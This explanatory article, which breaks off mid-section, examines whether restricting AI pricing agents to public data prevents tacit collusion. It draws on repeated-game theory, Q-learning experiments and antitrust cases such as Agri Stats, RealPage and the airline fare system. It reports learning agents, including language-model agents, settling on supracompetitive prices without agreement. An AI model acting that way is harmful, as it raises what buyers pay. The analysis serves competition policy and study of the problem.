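# Can restricting AI agents to public information prevent emergent coordination between them?

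## What coordination without an agreement is, and what the restriction would do

Pricing algorithms are computer programs that set a seller's prices. Airlines and hotels have used them since at least the 1980s, according to *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021). Early programs followed rules that people wrote. With newer ones, the owner sets a goal, usually profit, and the program learns by trial and error which prices serve it. When several sellers in one market use such programs, prices can settle above the competitive level, even though nobody told the programs to coordinate and the sellers never communicated with each other.

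One proposed control is a public-information rule, under which an agent (here, a program that sets prices, bids or quantities for its owner) may use only its owner's data and data open to the general public. Whether this rule can prevent coordination depends on how much the agents need to know about one another to coordinate. Most of the research concerns prices, so its findings may not hold for agents that bid in auctions or choose how much to produce.

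### Two sellers and two prices

Two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or a low price in every period. They choose at the same time, and their profits depend on both choices.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 15 |
| **A charges low** | A earns 15, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Suppose they meet only once. If B charges the high price, A earns 15 by charging the low price and 10 by charging the high one. If B charges the low price, A earns 6 by charging the low price and 2 by charging the high one. A earns more by charging the low price either way, and the same is true for B. So both charge the low price and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had charged the high price. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

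Repetition can change the answer, because B can now make its next price depend on A's last one. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives a simple strategy of this kind, which is to charge high as long as everyone has charged high, and to charge low for good once anyone has not. Whether A should undercut such a rival depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that A gives to next period's profit relative to profit now. Staying high is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting brings 15 once and 6 in every later period, which is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Staying high is at least as good when δ is 5/9 or more. If δ is 0.9, staying high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 69.

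The punishment can be temporary. One low round costs the undercutter at most 4, less than the one-off gain of 5, but two low rounds followed by a return to high prices are enough to deter undercutting once δ exceeds about 0.72. Economists call this pattern, in which sellers respond to a price cut by charging less for a time and then return to high prices, a reward-punishment scheme. Repetition makes such a scheme possible but does not guarantee it, because two sellers who charge low in every round, whatever has happened before, are also doing the best they can against each other.

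This assumes that B finds out about the cut. In the table it always does, since a seller that charged high and earned 2 can only have been undercut. In a real market, a bad week might come from a cheaper rival or just from fewer customers. A restriction on data would therefore have its effect by limiting monitoring, meaning what a seller can observe of its rivals' past actions.

### How high is too high

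The competitive price is the price at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Economists call it the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and in the table it is the low price. The monopoly price is the price a single owner of both firms would choose to maximise their joint profit. In the table it is the high price, which gives a joint profit of 20. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive. The competitive price can itself be above cost, because sellers whose products differ can charge more than cost without coordinating. Most experiments borrow their simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In that market, a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93.

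To compare results across markets, researchers use a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the agents capture:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If A and B both charge the high price in three rounds out of four and the low price in the fourth, each earns 9 on average, and the index is (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. If they took turns undercutting each other, they would average 8.5, for an index of 0.625, without ever charging the high price together. The index measures the outcome but not how the sellers reached it.

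The index also has to be read with care. Simulated agents usually choose from a fixed list of prices, and Calvano and colleagues point out that their index would be about 0.12 if the agents merely picked the listed price just above the competitive one. Some researchers, including Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, compute the index from prices instead of profits. The two versions can differ a lot. In the standard simulated market, a price of 1.70 is halfway between the benchmarks and scores 0.5 on prices, but it brings in about 0.7 of the extra profit.

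### How a learning agent uses what it sees

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. The state is the information on which the agent conditions its next action. An agent for seller A might take as its state the prices that both sellers charged last period. With two prices there are four such states and two actions in each, so the agent keeps eight numbers. Usually it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries another at random. After each round it revises one number:

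new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, and both sellers charged high last period. A's agent tries the low price, which it values at 90 in that state. B stays high, so A earns 15. The next state is "A low, B high". Suppose the agent has learned from earlier rounds that B answers a cut with low prices, so its highest estimate in that state is only 60. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (15 + 0.9 × 60) = 81 + 6.9 = 87.9. Undercutting earned the highest profit in the table, but its estimated value fell because it led to a state with a low estimate. An agent can learn this way to avoid price cuts without any notion of a cartel.

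Learning is slow because each round updates only one of an agent's estimates. With two sellers and 15 possible prices for each, there are 225 states and 3,375 estimates, and the agents in Calvano and colleagues' study typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Under certain conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy when the environment follows fixed rules. A rival that is also learning does not follow fixed rules, so there is no such guarantee about where the agents will end up.

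An agent cannot react to information that the designer leaves out of its state. If the state omits B's last price, A's agent can no longer respond one way when B held its price and another way when B cut it. If the state omits everything, the agent is stateless and keeps only two numbers, one for how well each price has paid. But B's price still affects that agent's profit. The same high price earns 10 in one round and 2 in another, depending on what B charges, so the agent still learns alongside B even when B's prices are hidden from it.

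### An agreement, a punishment scheme, or a failure to learn

Writers on this subject use "collusion" for three different things. Lawyers mostly mean an agreement. Harrington lists phrases American courts have used to define an agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and the European equivalent, a "concurrence of wills". In practice, courts decide cases on how the sellers reached their understanding, and successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence that the sellers communicated. Harrington imagines two managers who each install learning software that neither understands, without knowing of the other's choice. Prices and profits rise, and both managers keep the software. No message has passed between them, and Harrington concludes that they have not broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Assad and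 colleagues read current competition law the same way.

Economists use "collusion" to mean a reward-punishment scheme, whether or not anyone agreed to it. For Harrington, collusion requires a causal link between a seller's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow. High prices alone are not enough, since a government price floor would also produce them. Researchers can test software for this link in a way that they cannot test a manager. They let two agents finish learning, force one to cut its price for a single period, and watch the other. Calvano and colleagues did this in the first well-known Q-learning pricing experiments and saw the other agent cut its price too. Both then raised their prices again.

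The test may prove less than it first seemed to. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated it on 1,024 pairs of agents and found the same drop and return. They then forced one agent to *raise* its price, and in most pairs the rival still responded by cutting its own. They also calculated the most profitable way to depart from the high prices, given how the rival would react, and the gain averaged 17.5%. Punishment can't be what keeps prices high if the best deviation is still profitable, so this evidence suggests that some of what economists have taken for punishment schemes belongs in the third category.

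That category is high prices that come from faulty learning, with no punishment behind them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call it "spurious" collusion, meaning that the agents do not expect retaliation and are just missing a chance to earn more. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain one way it arises, which the payoff table can reproduce. Suppose A and B are stateless agents that consider only current profit, with α at 0.1, and each starts with an estimate of 8 for the high price and 9 for the low one. Both charge low and earn 6, so their estimate for low falls to 8.7, 8.43, 8.19 and then 7.97. The estimate for high stays at 8, because an agent updates only the action it takes. High now has the better estimate for both agents, so they switch in the same round and each earns 10, which raises that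 estimate further. They keep charging high until enough random trials of the low price, which earn 15 each, raise the estimate for low above the one for high. Then both earn 6 again and the cycle restarts. Neither agent sees the other's price at any point. Timing matters a great deal, though, because an agent that switched to high alone would earn 2 and soon return to low.

Faulty learning can also arise when a seller estimates demand from its own prices and sales and ignores its rivals' prices. Economists call such a seller oblivious. If its price rises happen to coincide with a rival's, it loses few customers, concludes that buyers hardly mind higher prices, and raises its price further.

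Assad and colleagues argue that prices of this kind would not last, because a better program or an alert manager would notice the high-priced rival and undercut it. That is plausible where somebody is looking, but Harrington's two managers see higher profits than before and have no obvious reason to replace the software. Researchers also disagree about how common the problem is. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues (2023), agents without memory priced competitively as long as they experimented enough at random, while *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes seemingly collusive prices from many "textbook" learning methods in many kinds of market. Because buyers pay the higher price whatever its cause, coordination is used here as the wider term for agents' choices settling above the competitive level because of how they respond to or learn alongside one another, with or without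 an agreement.

### The rule and its neighbours

The public-information rule has to cover both the data used to train a model and the data the finished model reads at runtime, when it produces a price. The runtime data are the model's state. For a Q-learning agent, training means filling in the table of estimates. If the rule covered only runtime, a supplier could train one model on the confidential contracts of ten competing firms and then sell each firm a copy that reads only public prices. The rule therefore bars both the state and the training data from containing anything about a rival that is not open to the general public. The agent can still use its owner's prices, sales, costs and stock, and every price that a rival posts. The rule does not limit how fast the agent reads those prices, how it reacts to them or what goal it pursues.

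The best-known use of the rule is the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, which a federal judge approved in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement is looser than the strict rule because it allows training on some confidential data from rivals once the data is at least a year old.

Evidence on the rule comes from comparing four information regimes.

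| Regime | What the agent may use about rivals | Example from renting | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public rival data | Everything public, plus nonpublic competitor data | Advertised rents, signed rents and occupancy | Forbidden |
| Public rival data only | Whatever any member of the public can get, at once | Today's advertised rents | Allowed |
| Delayed or averaged public data | Public data after a lag, or only as an average | Last month's average advertised rent | Allowed, but stricter than the rule requires |
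| No rival data | Nothing | The landlord's own rents and vacancies | Allowed, but stricter than the rule requires |

The rule moves agents from the first row to the second. The standard Q-learning experiments start in the second row, because their agents see each seller's prices from the last period and nothing else about the rival. Calvano and colleagues thought this realistic for many online marketplaces, and noted that Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. If agents coordinate there, the rule has not removed what they needed to do so. The lower rows show whether a stricter restriction would work better. For instance, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares agents that see a rival's current price, agents that see only its average price since their own last update, and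 agents that see nothing.

The step from the first row to the second is bigger in some markets than in others, because the price actually paid may be secret even when the list price is public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) in the RealPage case treats a flat's asking rent and any publicly offered discount as public, but not the rent in the signed lease, unless the public can readily find it. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat at 2,000 dollars a month and signs a tenant at 1,850. The landlord has moved from high to low in the payoff table, but a competitor's agent that obeys the rule still sees "high" and would not begin a punishment that depends on posted prices. The competitor might notice only that its own flats take longer to fill. Where online shops charge every customer the posted price, an agent under the same rule would still see a rival's price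 cuts.

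## The case that private data is the danger

Supporters of the public-information rule want discounts like the one in the landlord's signed lease to stay hidden from rivals. If competitors learned of such a discount within days, they could cut their own rents, and a landlord who expected that would have less reason to offer it. American courts have heard versions of this argument since 1921, in disputes over lumber, cardboard boxes, plasterboard, salaries and chicken. The legal preference for public data comes from those cases.

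### What sellers can do with each other's figures

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains why the government sued Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected figures from meat processors and sold them back to the processors in reports. It calls the problem "market observability", meaning how well firms can see their competitors' strategic choices. Sellers who already have an understanding can use the figures to find and punish anyone who breaks it, and the ability to do so may make other sellers more inclined to reach one. Even sellers who never reach an understanding may compete less hard, because each expects the others to see a price cut and match it. Figures on output and costs can have similar effects, since a seller who knows how much a rival produces, and at what cost, can better predict its prices.

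Private data also weaken buyers. Agri Stats told a chicken processor how its price for a particular cut compared with the national average, how much more it would earn by charging that average, and where it ranked, for example fifth out of six. A processor near the bottom could raise its price with little risk, because most of the buyer's alternatives cost more. The supermarket buying the chicken had no such ranking, and Agri Stats refused to sell it one. When the Justice Department announced the settlement, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its Antitrust Division, said it is a red flag when companies find data too sensitive for the wider market but share it with their closest competitors.

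Publishing the same figures would also help rivals, but buyers could then find the cheapest seller, so a price cut would bring in more business. This is the main legal reason for treating public data as safer. It depends on the balance of these effects, and in some markets sellers may gain more from publication than buyers do.

### Lumber in 1921

The argument first reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921). The defendants were 365 hardwood producers who made about a third of the country's output. Each sent a central office an exact copy of every order, including the buyer's name and the price. They also reported daily shipments, monthly production and stock, and current price lists. The office could audit the reports and dropped members who stopped sending them. In return, members received a weekly list of one another's sales. They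 also held 49 meetings in just over a year and answered questionnaires about their expected production. F. R. Gadd, who ran the exchange, sent letters warning against overproduction and predicting higher prices.

The Court found an illegal conspiracy by six votes to three, although the government could not point to an agreed price or level of output. In the Court's view, the members' readiness to follow their shrewdest competitors, the steady talk of "harmony" and the reports themselves served the same purpose as an agreement, because the reports made the discovery of price cuts "inevitable and immediate". The government's lawyers had argued that the exchange worked better than an ordinary cartel, whose members can lie to each other about their prices. Every member of the exchange would know of a cut within a few days.

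There is better evidence of what the members wanted than of how the exchange affected prices. One member wrote that the first report let it charge $6 more per thousand feet for a special oak item, because it learned that others were getting more. Some kinds of oak nearly quadrupled in price during 1919, but the Court acknowledged that prices were rising generally that year and that wet weather had held back production.

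The judges also disagreed about whether the data were private. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, pointed out that the producers had filed every report with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and had opened their district meetings to the public. He thought the exchange gave small, isolated mills the kind of market news that the government already published for grain and cotton. Justice Holmes, also dissenting, wrote that he had supposed the Sherman Act "did not set itself against knowledge", and he would have let the exchange continue. The majority replied that published market reports go to both buyers and sellers, while the exchange's reports went only to sellers, along with an expert's advice to act together. The majority cared more about who received the data than about whether an outsider could have obtained them.

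### Four later exchanges

Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court approved an information exchange among flooring makers. The association circulated average production costs, freight rates from a single town in Michigan, and summaries of past sales, prices and stocks. The government suspected that members were adding the average cost to the freight rate to set a common delivered price. The Court agreed that they could have done so but found no proof that they had. The summaries covered completed sales and did not link figures to particular members or customers, and the association made its statistics available to the trade press and the government. The Court held that sellers may openly share such facts as long as they do not use them to agree on prices or output.

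*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) involved much less data. Makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States would ask a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and they expected to answer the same question in return. No central office or schedule governed these exchanges, and prices were falling. The Court still found a violation, because a seller who learned a rival's price usually quoted about the same one, which kept prices from falling further. It found no agreement about what to charge, but held that the sellers' mutual willingness to answer was enough joint action for the Sherman Act. Three dissenting justices were not persuaded that the exchange had done any harm in a market that new firms could easily enter and often did.

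In *United States v. United States Gypsum Company* (1978), makers of plasterboard telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering to specific customers. The calls let a seller find out whether a buyer who claimed to have a lower offer was bluffing. The companies said they had to check because the law on price discrimination let them give one customer a special discount only to meet a rival's offer. The Court answered that a good-faith belief in the offer was enough. But this was a criminal case, and the Court held that an effect on prices could not by itself prove criminal intent, so the companies' convictions did not stand. It added that exchanges of information can make markets more efficient and are not automatically illegal, though exchanges of current prices carry the greatest risk to competition. Courts therefore judge most exchanges under the "rule of reason", weighing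 their harms against their benefits, whereas price-fixing is illegal "per se", without that weighing.

A federal appeals court applied the same approach to wages in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). According to the complaint, fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had shared detailed data on what they paid managers and technical staff, and had met to discuss current and future salary budgets. A consultant combined some of the figures, but in groups as small as three companies, and the employees never saw them. The court let the suit go ahead without deciding whether the exchange had held down pay.

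| Exchange | Age of the data | Level of detail | Could the other side of the market see it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwood, 1921 | Days old, plus forecasts | Every sale, with the buyer's name | The judges disagreed | Illegal |
| Flooring, 1925 | Past sales | Averages and totals | Yes | Legal |
| Boxes, 1969 | Latest price | One customer at a time | No | Illegal |
| Plasterboard, 1978 | Current offer | One customer at a time | No | Not illegal per se; convictions did not stand |
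| Oil company salaries, 2001 | Current and planned | By job, some averages of three firms | No | Suit could proceed |

The columns of the table correspond to the tests courts now use. Recent data matter most because a seller can still respond to them. How quickly data go out of date depends on the market. The Justice Department notes that a price from several months ago may still be current if contracts run for a year. A seller can use specific data, such as one customer's price, to decide where to respond. Averages hide individual prices only if enough firms contribute. If two landlords' average rent is 1,900 dollars, the one charging 2,000 knows that the other charges 1,800. If five landlords have the same average, the one charging 2,000 can work out only that the other four charge 1,875 on average. Public availability counts in favour of an exchange because buyers, or in *Todd* the employees,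 can use the data to bargain.

### The safety zone and its withdrawal

For many years American agencies set numerical thresholds for these tests. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists the conditions. The agencies normally left an exchange alone if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each statistic, no firm supplied more than 25 percent of it, and nobody could work out an individual firm's figures. This "safety zone" came from policy statements on health care, but companies in other industries relied on it too.

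The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023. In a speech at the time, Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the Antitrust Division, argued that algorithms could draw useful conclusions about competitors from data that looked old or aggregated. If that is right, age and averaging offer less protection than they did when people read the reports. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, partly because they did not address artificial intelligence and algorithmic pricing. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. ITIF wants the safety zone restored as a minimum, arguing that most information sharing is beneficial and that firms need to know what is allowed.

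Unlike the public-information rule, the safety zone let competitors use private data about each other once it was old and aggregated enough. Its thresholds also reflected a judgement about what human managers could do with a report, and a model trained on thousands of reports might do more.

### Agri Stats

The Agri Stats case is the government's most developed recent use of the doctrine, and it involved an exchange that was riskier by every test in the table. The company took figures directly from processors' accounting systems, audited them and usually named the firms in its reports. Its weekly reports contained data between 6 and 13 days old, and some product categories had only two contributors.

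The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors responding to the sales reports were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats had marked as low as to reduce one it had marked as high. In a competitive market, he reasoned, unusually low prices should rise about as often as unusually high ones fall. Rysman also studied what happened after Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports because of private lawsuits. After adjusting for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when the processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped.

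These estimates bear on the public-information rule because less detailed public figures from the Department of Agriculture were available alongside Agri Stats, and if Rysman is right, taking away the private reports lowered prices anyway. But he was the plaintiffs' expert, the pork and turkey figures are the upper ends of his range, and the case settled before a trial could test his estimates. Agri Stats denies the harm. Its president said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), whereas the government says they kept output below the competitive level. The reports also went to people negotiating contracts whose prices were secret, while an online shop that posts its prices keeps much less private.

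In February 2026 Judge John Tunheim refused to decide the case without a trial. MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026) reports that he found important facts still in dispute, including facts about the company's contracts with its customers, which were the restraint the government was challenging. The settlement that the parties filed on 7 May ends the sales reports. Agri Stats may still report production, cost and labour figures, mostly as industry averages, if they are at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old where they reflect production decisions. Statistics that cover at least half of a meat segment's sales need at least three contributors, with none supplying more than 70 percent. Agri Stats must also offer most of its reports to buyers on reasonable terms.

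The settlement's limits on contributors are looser than those of the old safety zone, and its 45-day limit is half the zone's three months. The government relies instead on banning the price reports and opening the other reports to buyers. A subsidiary of Agri Stats can still sell broader price averages to anyone. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that enforcers may accept price comparisons that are aggregated enough, in *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement "a slap on the wrist" in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026).

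The settlement has bound Agri Stats since 18 May 2026, when the court ordered it to comply while approval was pending. The Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), published on 5 June, began a 60-day public comment period, and the court can make the judgment final once that process is over. Private cases continue separately. In one, a judge in Illinois rejected turkey buyers' rule-of-reason claims on 7 July, including the claim that the exchange through Agri Stats was illegal in itself, but sent their claims of an outright conspiracy to trial, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026). The exchange may therefore be easier to use as evidence of a conspiracy than to challenge on its own. Chicken consumers have also settled with Agri Stats, and *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reported in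 August that they had asked for final approval.

### Signals that anyone could see

Making data public might not be enough to prevent coordination, although the cases so far suggest that it solves most of the problem. US airlines, for example, sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to reservation systems at least once a day. Travel agents and every other airline could see the fares. In 1992 the Justice Department sued the company and eight airlines, alleging that they were using this system to negotiate.

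Suppose an airline wants to raise a fare from 200 to 240 dollars. It files the new fare with a first ticket date two weeks away, so nobody can buy it yet, and puts an end date on the old one. If its rival files the same change, both fares go up on that date. If the rival refuses, the airline can postpone or withdraw the increase without having lost any passengers. It can also press the rival by filing a cheap fare on a route where the rival earns a lot, with the same end date and a footnote code that connects the two routes. The rival can infer that the cheap fare will disappear if it accepts the increase.

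Airlines could use future fares to negotiate because proposing one cost them nothing. An airline that raised a fare immediately would lose passengers until its rivals followed, a risk it might not be willing to take. Announcing a future fare let it find out first whether they would follow. The daily updates let rivals reply quickly, and the dates and codes let airlines attach conditions to their offers. Passengers gained little, since they could not buy the future fares and the airlines often changed them before they took effect. The last of the airlines settled in 1994 without a trial. The settlement restricted advance dates and linking codes but allowed airlines to keep publishing fares that people could buy.

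A public-information rule would have permitted the airlines' system, because outsiders could see the fares. It would also have permitted the announcements in the *Petroleum Products* litigation. Several western states accused oil companies of coordinating by publicly announcing changes in the prices and discounts they gave to petrol stations. The trial judge ruled for the companies, but a federal appeals court revived the claims in 1990. Each station bought from a single supplier, which could tell it about prices directly, so a jury could conclude that the public announcements were meant for competitors. The court said that the legality of an exchange should not depend on its form, such as whether it was a private call or a press release.

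The European Court of Justice took a more lenient view of public announcements in the *Wood Pulp* case. Pulp producers told their customers each quarter what they would charge in the next, and the trade press quickly spread the news. The European Commission saw this as a way of coordinating prices, but in 1993 the court overturned its main findings. The court held that similar prices prove collusion only when nothing else plausibly explains them, and experts it had appointed thought the structure of the market was a better explanation. Paper makers had wanted the advance prices because pulp was a large part of their costs. The court added that a producer announcing a price could not be sure what the others would do.

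The law treats private contact much more harshly. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile operators met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The same European court held that a single meeting can be enough if it removes uncertainty about what competitors will do and when. It also allowed regulators to presume that companies still active in the market use what they heard, unless the companies prove otherwise.

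To separate useful publicity from signalling, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors define information as "genuinely public" if competitors and customers can all get it with equal ease and at equal cost. The guidelines also warn that a public statement about future prices may tell competitors something important without committing the company to its customers. Together, these criteria are a better test than visibility alone, and the airlines' future fares would fail it. But posted prices that customers can pay today pass easily, so sellers are still free to watch each other's and respond.

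### People who need to talk

American law deliberately permits sellers to coordinate by watching each other's public prices, and Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* gives two reasons why. First, such coordination is hard to prove, because sellers' prices also move together when their costs rise or demand changes. Second, it is hard to remedy, because a court would have to set prices itself or stop firms from publishing them, and either could hurt buyers more than the coordination does. European law similarly lets a company adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, as long as it decides alone.

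The rules on information exchange therefore target contact between sellers, on the assumption that people find it difficult to coordinate without it. The lumber producers needed meetings, audits and Gadd's letters. The box makers had to ask each other about individual customers, and the airlines used future fares to find out whether an increase would hold. Each contact gave competitors information or reassurance they lacked, and left evidence for investigators. Even where sellers had not fixed a price, a court could treat their arrangement to share data as the agreement the law requires.

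A learning agent that obeys the public-information rule involves no such arrangement. It reads public prices and adjusts its own based on what has been profitable. The rule prevents coordination if the agent needs a rival's private data to coordinate. But if public prices are enough, prices stay high and the rule removes the evidence that courts have relied on.

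## The case that public prices are enough

If private data are dangerous mainly because they expose price cuts, sellers that post their prices can coordinate without private data. The lumber producers of 1921 needed a central office, audits and weekly reports to learn what their competitors were charging, but an online shop can load its competitors' pages. This argument against the public-information rule comes from the theory of repeated games, which economists have used since the 1960s to explain how firms that compete repeatedly in the same market can keep prices high without an enforceable contract.

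### What a price cut costs the seller that makes it

In the simplest version, everyone charges a high price until somebody undercuts, and then everyone charges a low price permanently. The idea goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) restates the proof that this works whenever the players are patient enough.

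For sellers A and B in the payoff table, that means a δ of at least 5/9. A seller who undercuts gains 5 at once (15 instead of 10) and then loses 4 in every later period (6 instead of 10). Nobody has to enforce the punishment, because once A expects B to charge low, charging low is A's best choice too.

An agent needs only the two sellers' last prices to follow this strategy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model AI pricing agents, which charge a high price if both sellers did so in the previous period and a low price otherwise. A's agent can get A's last price from its owner's data and B's from B's website. It does not need B's costs, stock, sales or plans, so a public-information rule leaves the whole strategy available.

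Sellers may need to see only each other's current prices to keep profits above the competitive level. Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* models two firms that take turns setting prices, each reacting only to the other's current price. In some equilibria, the price stays constant because each firm expects the other to match a cut but not a rise. In others, the firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the cycle starts again. Profits stay above the competitive level in every equilibrium where the firms react only to current prices.

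### A cut that rivals see late

So far, B has learned of a cut before choosing its next price. Suppose instead that B's own sales vary too much to give the cut away, and that B relies on a price report that comes out later, so that it can respond only k periods after the cut. A can then earn 15 for k periods before its profit drops to 6, which makes undercutting worth (15 − 9δ^k)/(1 − δ), against 10/(1 − δ) for keeping the price high. The condition for high prices becomes

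δ^k ≥ 5/9

For k = 3, δ must be at least 0.82, and for k = 12 it must be at least 0.95.

Those thresholds are easier to meet when sellers reprice often, because δ rises as the period gets shorter. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, δ is 0.909 if sellers set prices once a year, 0.992 if they do it monthly and 0.9997 if they do it daily. An agent that reprices every hour hardly discounts the next period. If its rival also checks every hour, a price cut brings in extra profit for only an hour before the rival responds.

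δ^k is the discount over the whole delay, so the result depends on the calendar time between the price cut and the response. With 10 percent interest and the profits in the table, A would need more than six years of unnoticed undercutting to come out ahead. That is implausibly long, which suggests that real sellers are impatient for reasons other than interest. If there is also a 10 percent chance each month that the market changes enough to end the old pattern, the monthly δ falls to about 0.89, and a six-month delay is enough to make undercutting profitable.

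The number of sellers also matters. If ten firms sell an identical product and make no profit when they compete, a firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole market and earn almost ten times its former share. The condition is then δ^k ≥ 0.9, which at 10 percent interest fails once the delay exceeds about 13 months. A lag of days or weeks in public data would therefore rarely stop patient sellers from coordinating by itself.

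### A cut that rivals see unclearly

Noise is a bigger obstacle than delay. Suppose landlords A and B cannot see each other's signed rents and have only a published rent index, which comes out either normal or low. When both charge the high rent, the index is low with probability p, by bad luck. When one of them secretly cuts its rent, the index is low with a higher probability, q. The landlords charge high rents until the first low reading and low rents from then on.

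Let v be the value of still being in the high-rent phase, over and above what permanent low rents would bring. Each period of high rents adds 4, and the phase survives to the next period with probability 1 − p, so v = 4 + δ(1 − p)v, or v = 4/(1 − δ(1 − p)). A landlord that cuts gains 5 now and raises the chance of losing v from p to q. The cut does not pay if δ(q − p)v is at least 5, which gives

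4δ(q − p) ≥ 5(1 − δ(1 − p))

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, δ has to be at least 0.77. If the index is less sensitive and q is 0.3, δ has to be at least 0.94. If q is 0.2, no δ below 1 is high enough. In general, with these profits, a low reading has to be more than 2.25 times as likely after a cut as without one. Otherwise, false alarms destroy so much profit that the threat of losing the rest doesn't deter a cut.

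| What the other seller learns about a cut | Smallest δ that can keep prices high |
|---|---|
| The exact price, before its next move | 0.56 |
| The exact price, 3 periods after the cut | 0.82 |
| The exact price, 12 periods after the cut | 0.95 |
| A low reading with probability 0.6 (0.1 without a cut) | 0.77 |
| A low reading with probability 0.3 (0.1 without a cut) | 0.94 |
| A low reading with probability 0.2 (0.1 without a cut) | None |

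Sellers that set prices monthly and discount only for interest have a δ of about 0.99, which is above every threshold in the table except the last. So a rule on data that makes monitoring only somewhat worse may still let patient sellers coordinate. The rule has to make the remaining signals very poor to stop them altogether.

### Price wars that nobody deserved

Permanent punishment is wasteful when signals are noisy. With p at 0.1, the landlords' high rents last ten periods on average before chance ends them permanently. If δ is 0.95 and q is 0.6, each landlord's discounted average is about 7.4 per period. Four periods of low rents would be enough to deter cuts, and returning to high rents afterward would raise that average to about 9.0.

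Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) presents the best-known model of this kind. Firms in the model choose how much to produce, so it applies most directly to agents that set quantities. Each firm knows the market price and its own output but not the output of the others, so a low price may mean that another firm overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms hold output down until the price falls below a trigger level, produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, and then cut back again.

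In equilibrium no firm cheats, and they can all work this out. They still start a price war when the price falls below a trigger level, because if they ignored low prices, each would gain by producing more. Green and Porter give the example of a trade association that sends its members weekly prices. If an ordinary week has a 2.5 percent chance of a price below the trigger and each price war lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one price war a year. They note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railway freight in the 1880s. The firms earn the most by keeping the price below the monopoly level, because this reduces the temptation to cheat and so allows fewer and shorter price wars.

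In Green and Porter's model, occasional price collapses help keep prices high the rest of the time. Before this model, economists usually took such collapses as evidence that a cartel kept breaking down, and some argued that the authorities could therefore leave the industry alone.

The firms in this model use their own data and one shared price. Game theorists call a signal public when all the players see it, even if nobody outside the industry does, so whether the public-information rule lets the firms use this price depends on who else can see it. The rule would bar an agent from using the trade association's members-only figures but would allow the same figures once the association published them, and the scheme would work equally well in both cases.

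It matters that every firm sees the same figure, because otherwise they would disagree about when a price war had begun. Keppo and colleagues extend the point to two agents with unequal access to market data. The agent that sees less cannot reliably detect price cuts, so its threat to punish them is weaker and both agents must be more patient to keep prices high. In their experiments with language models, unequal access reduced prices from 22 percent to 7 percent above the competitive level. But every seller can see published prices, so a public-information rule does not create this inequality and might remove it where one firm has had better private data.

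### Knowing who made the cut

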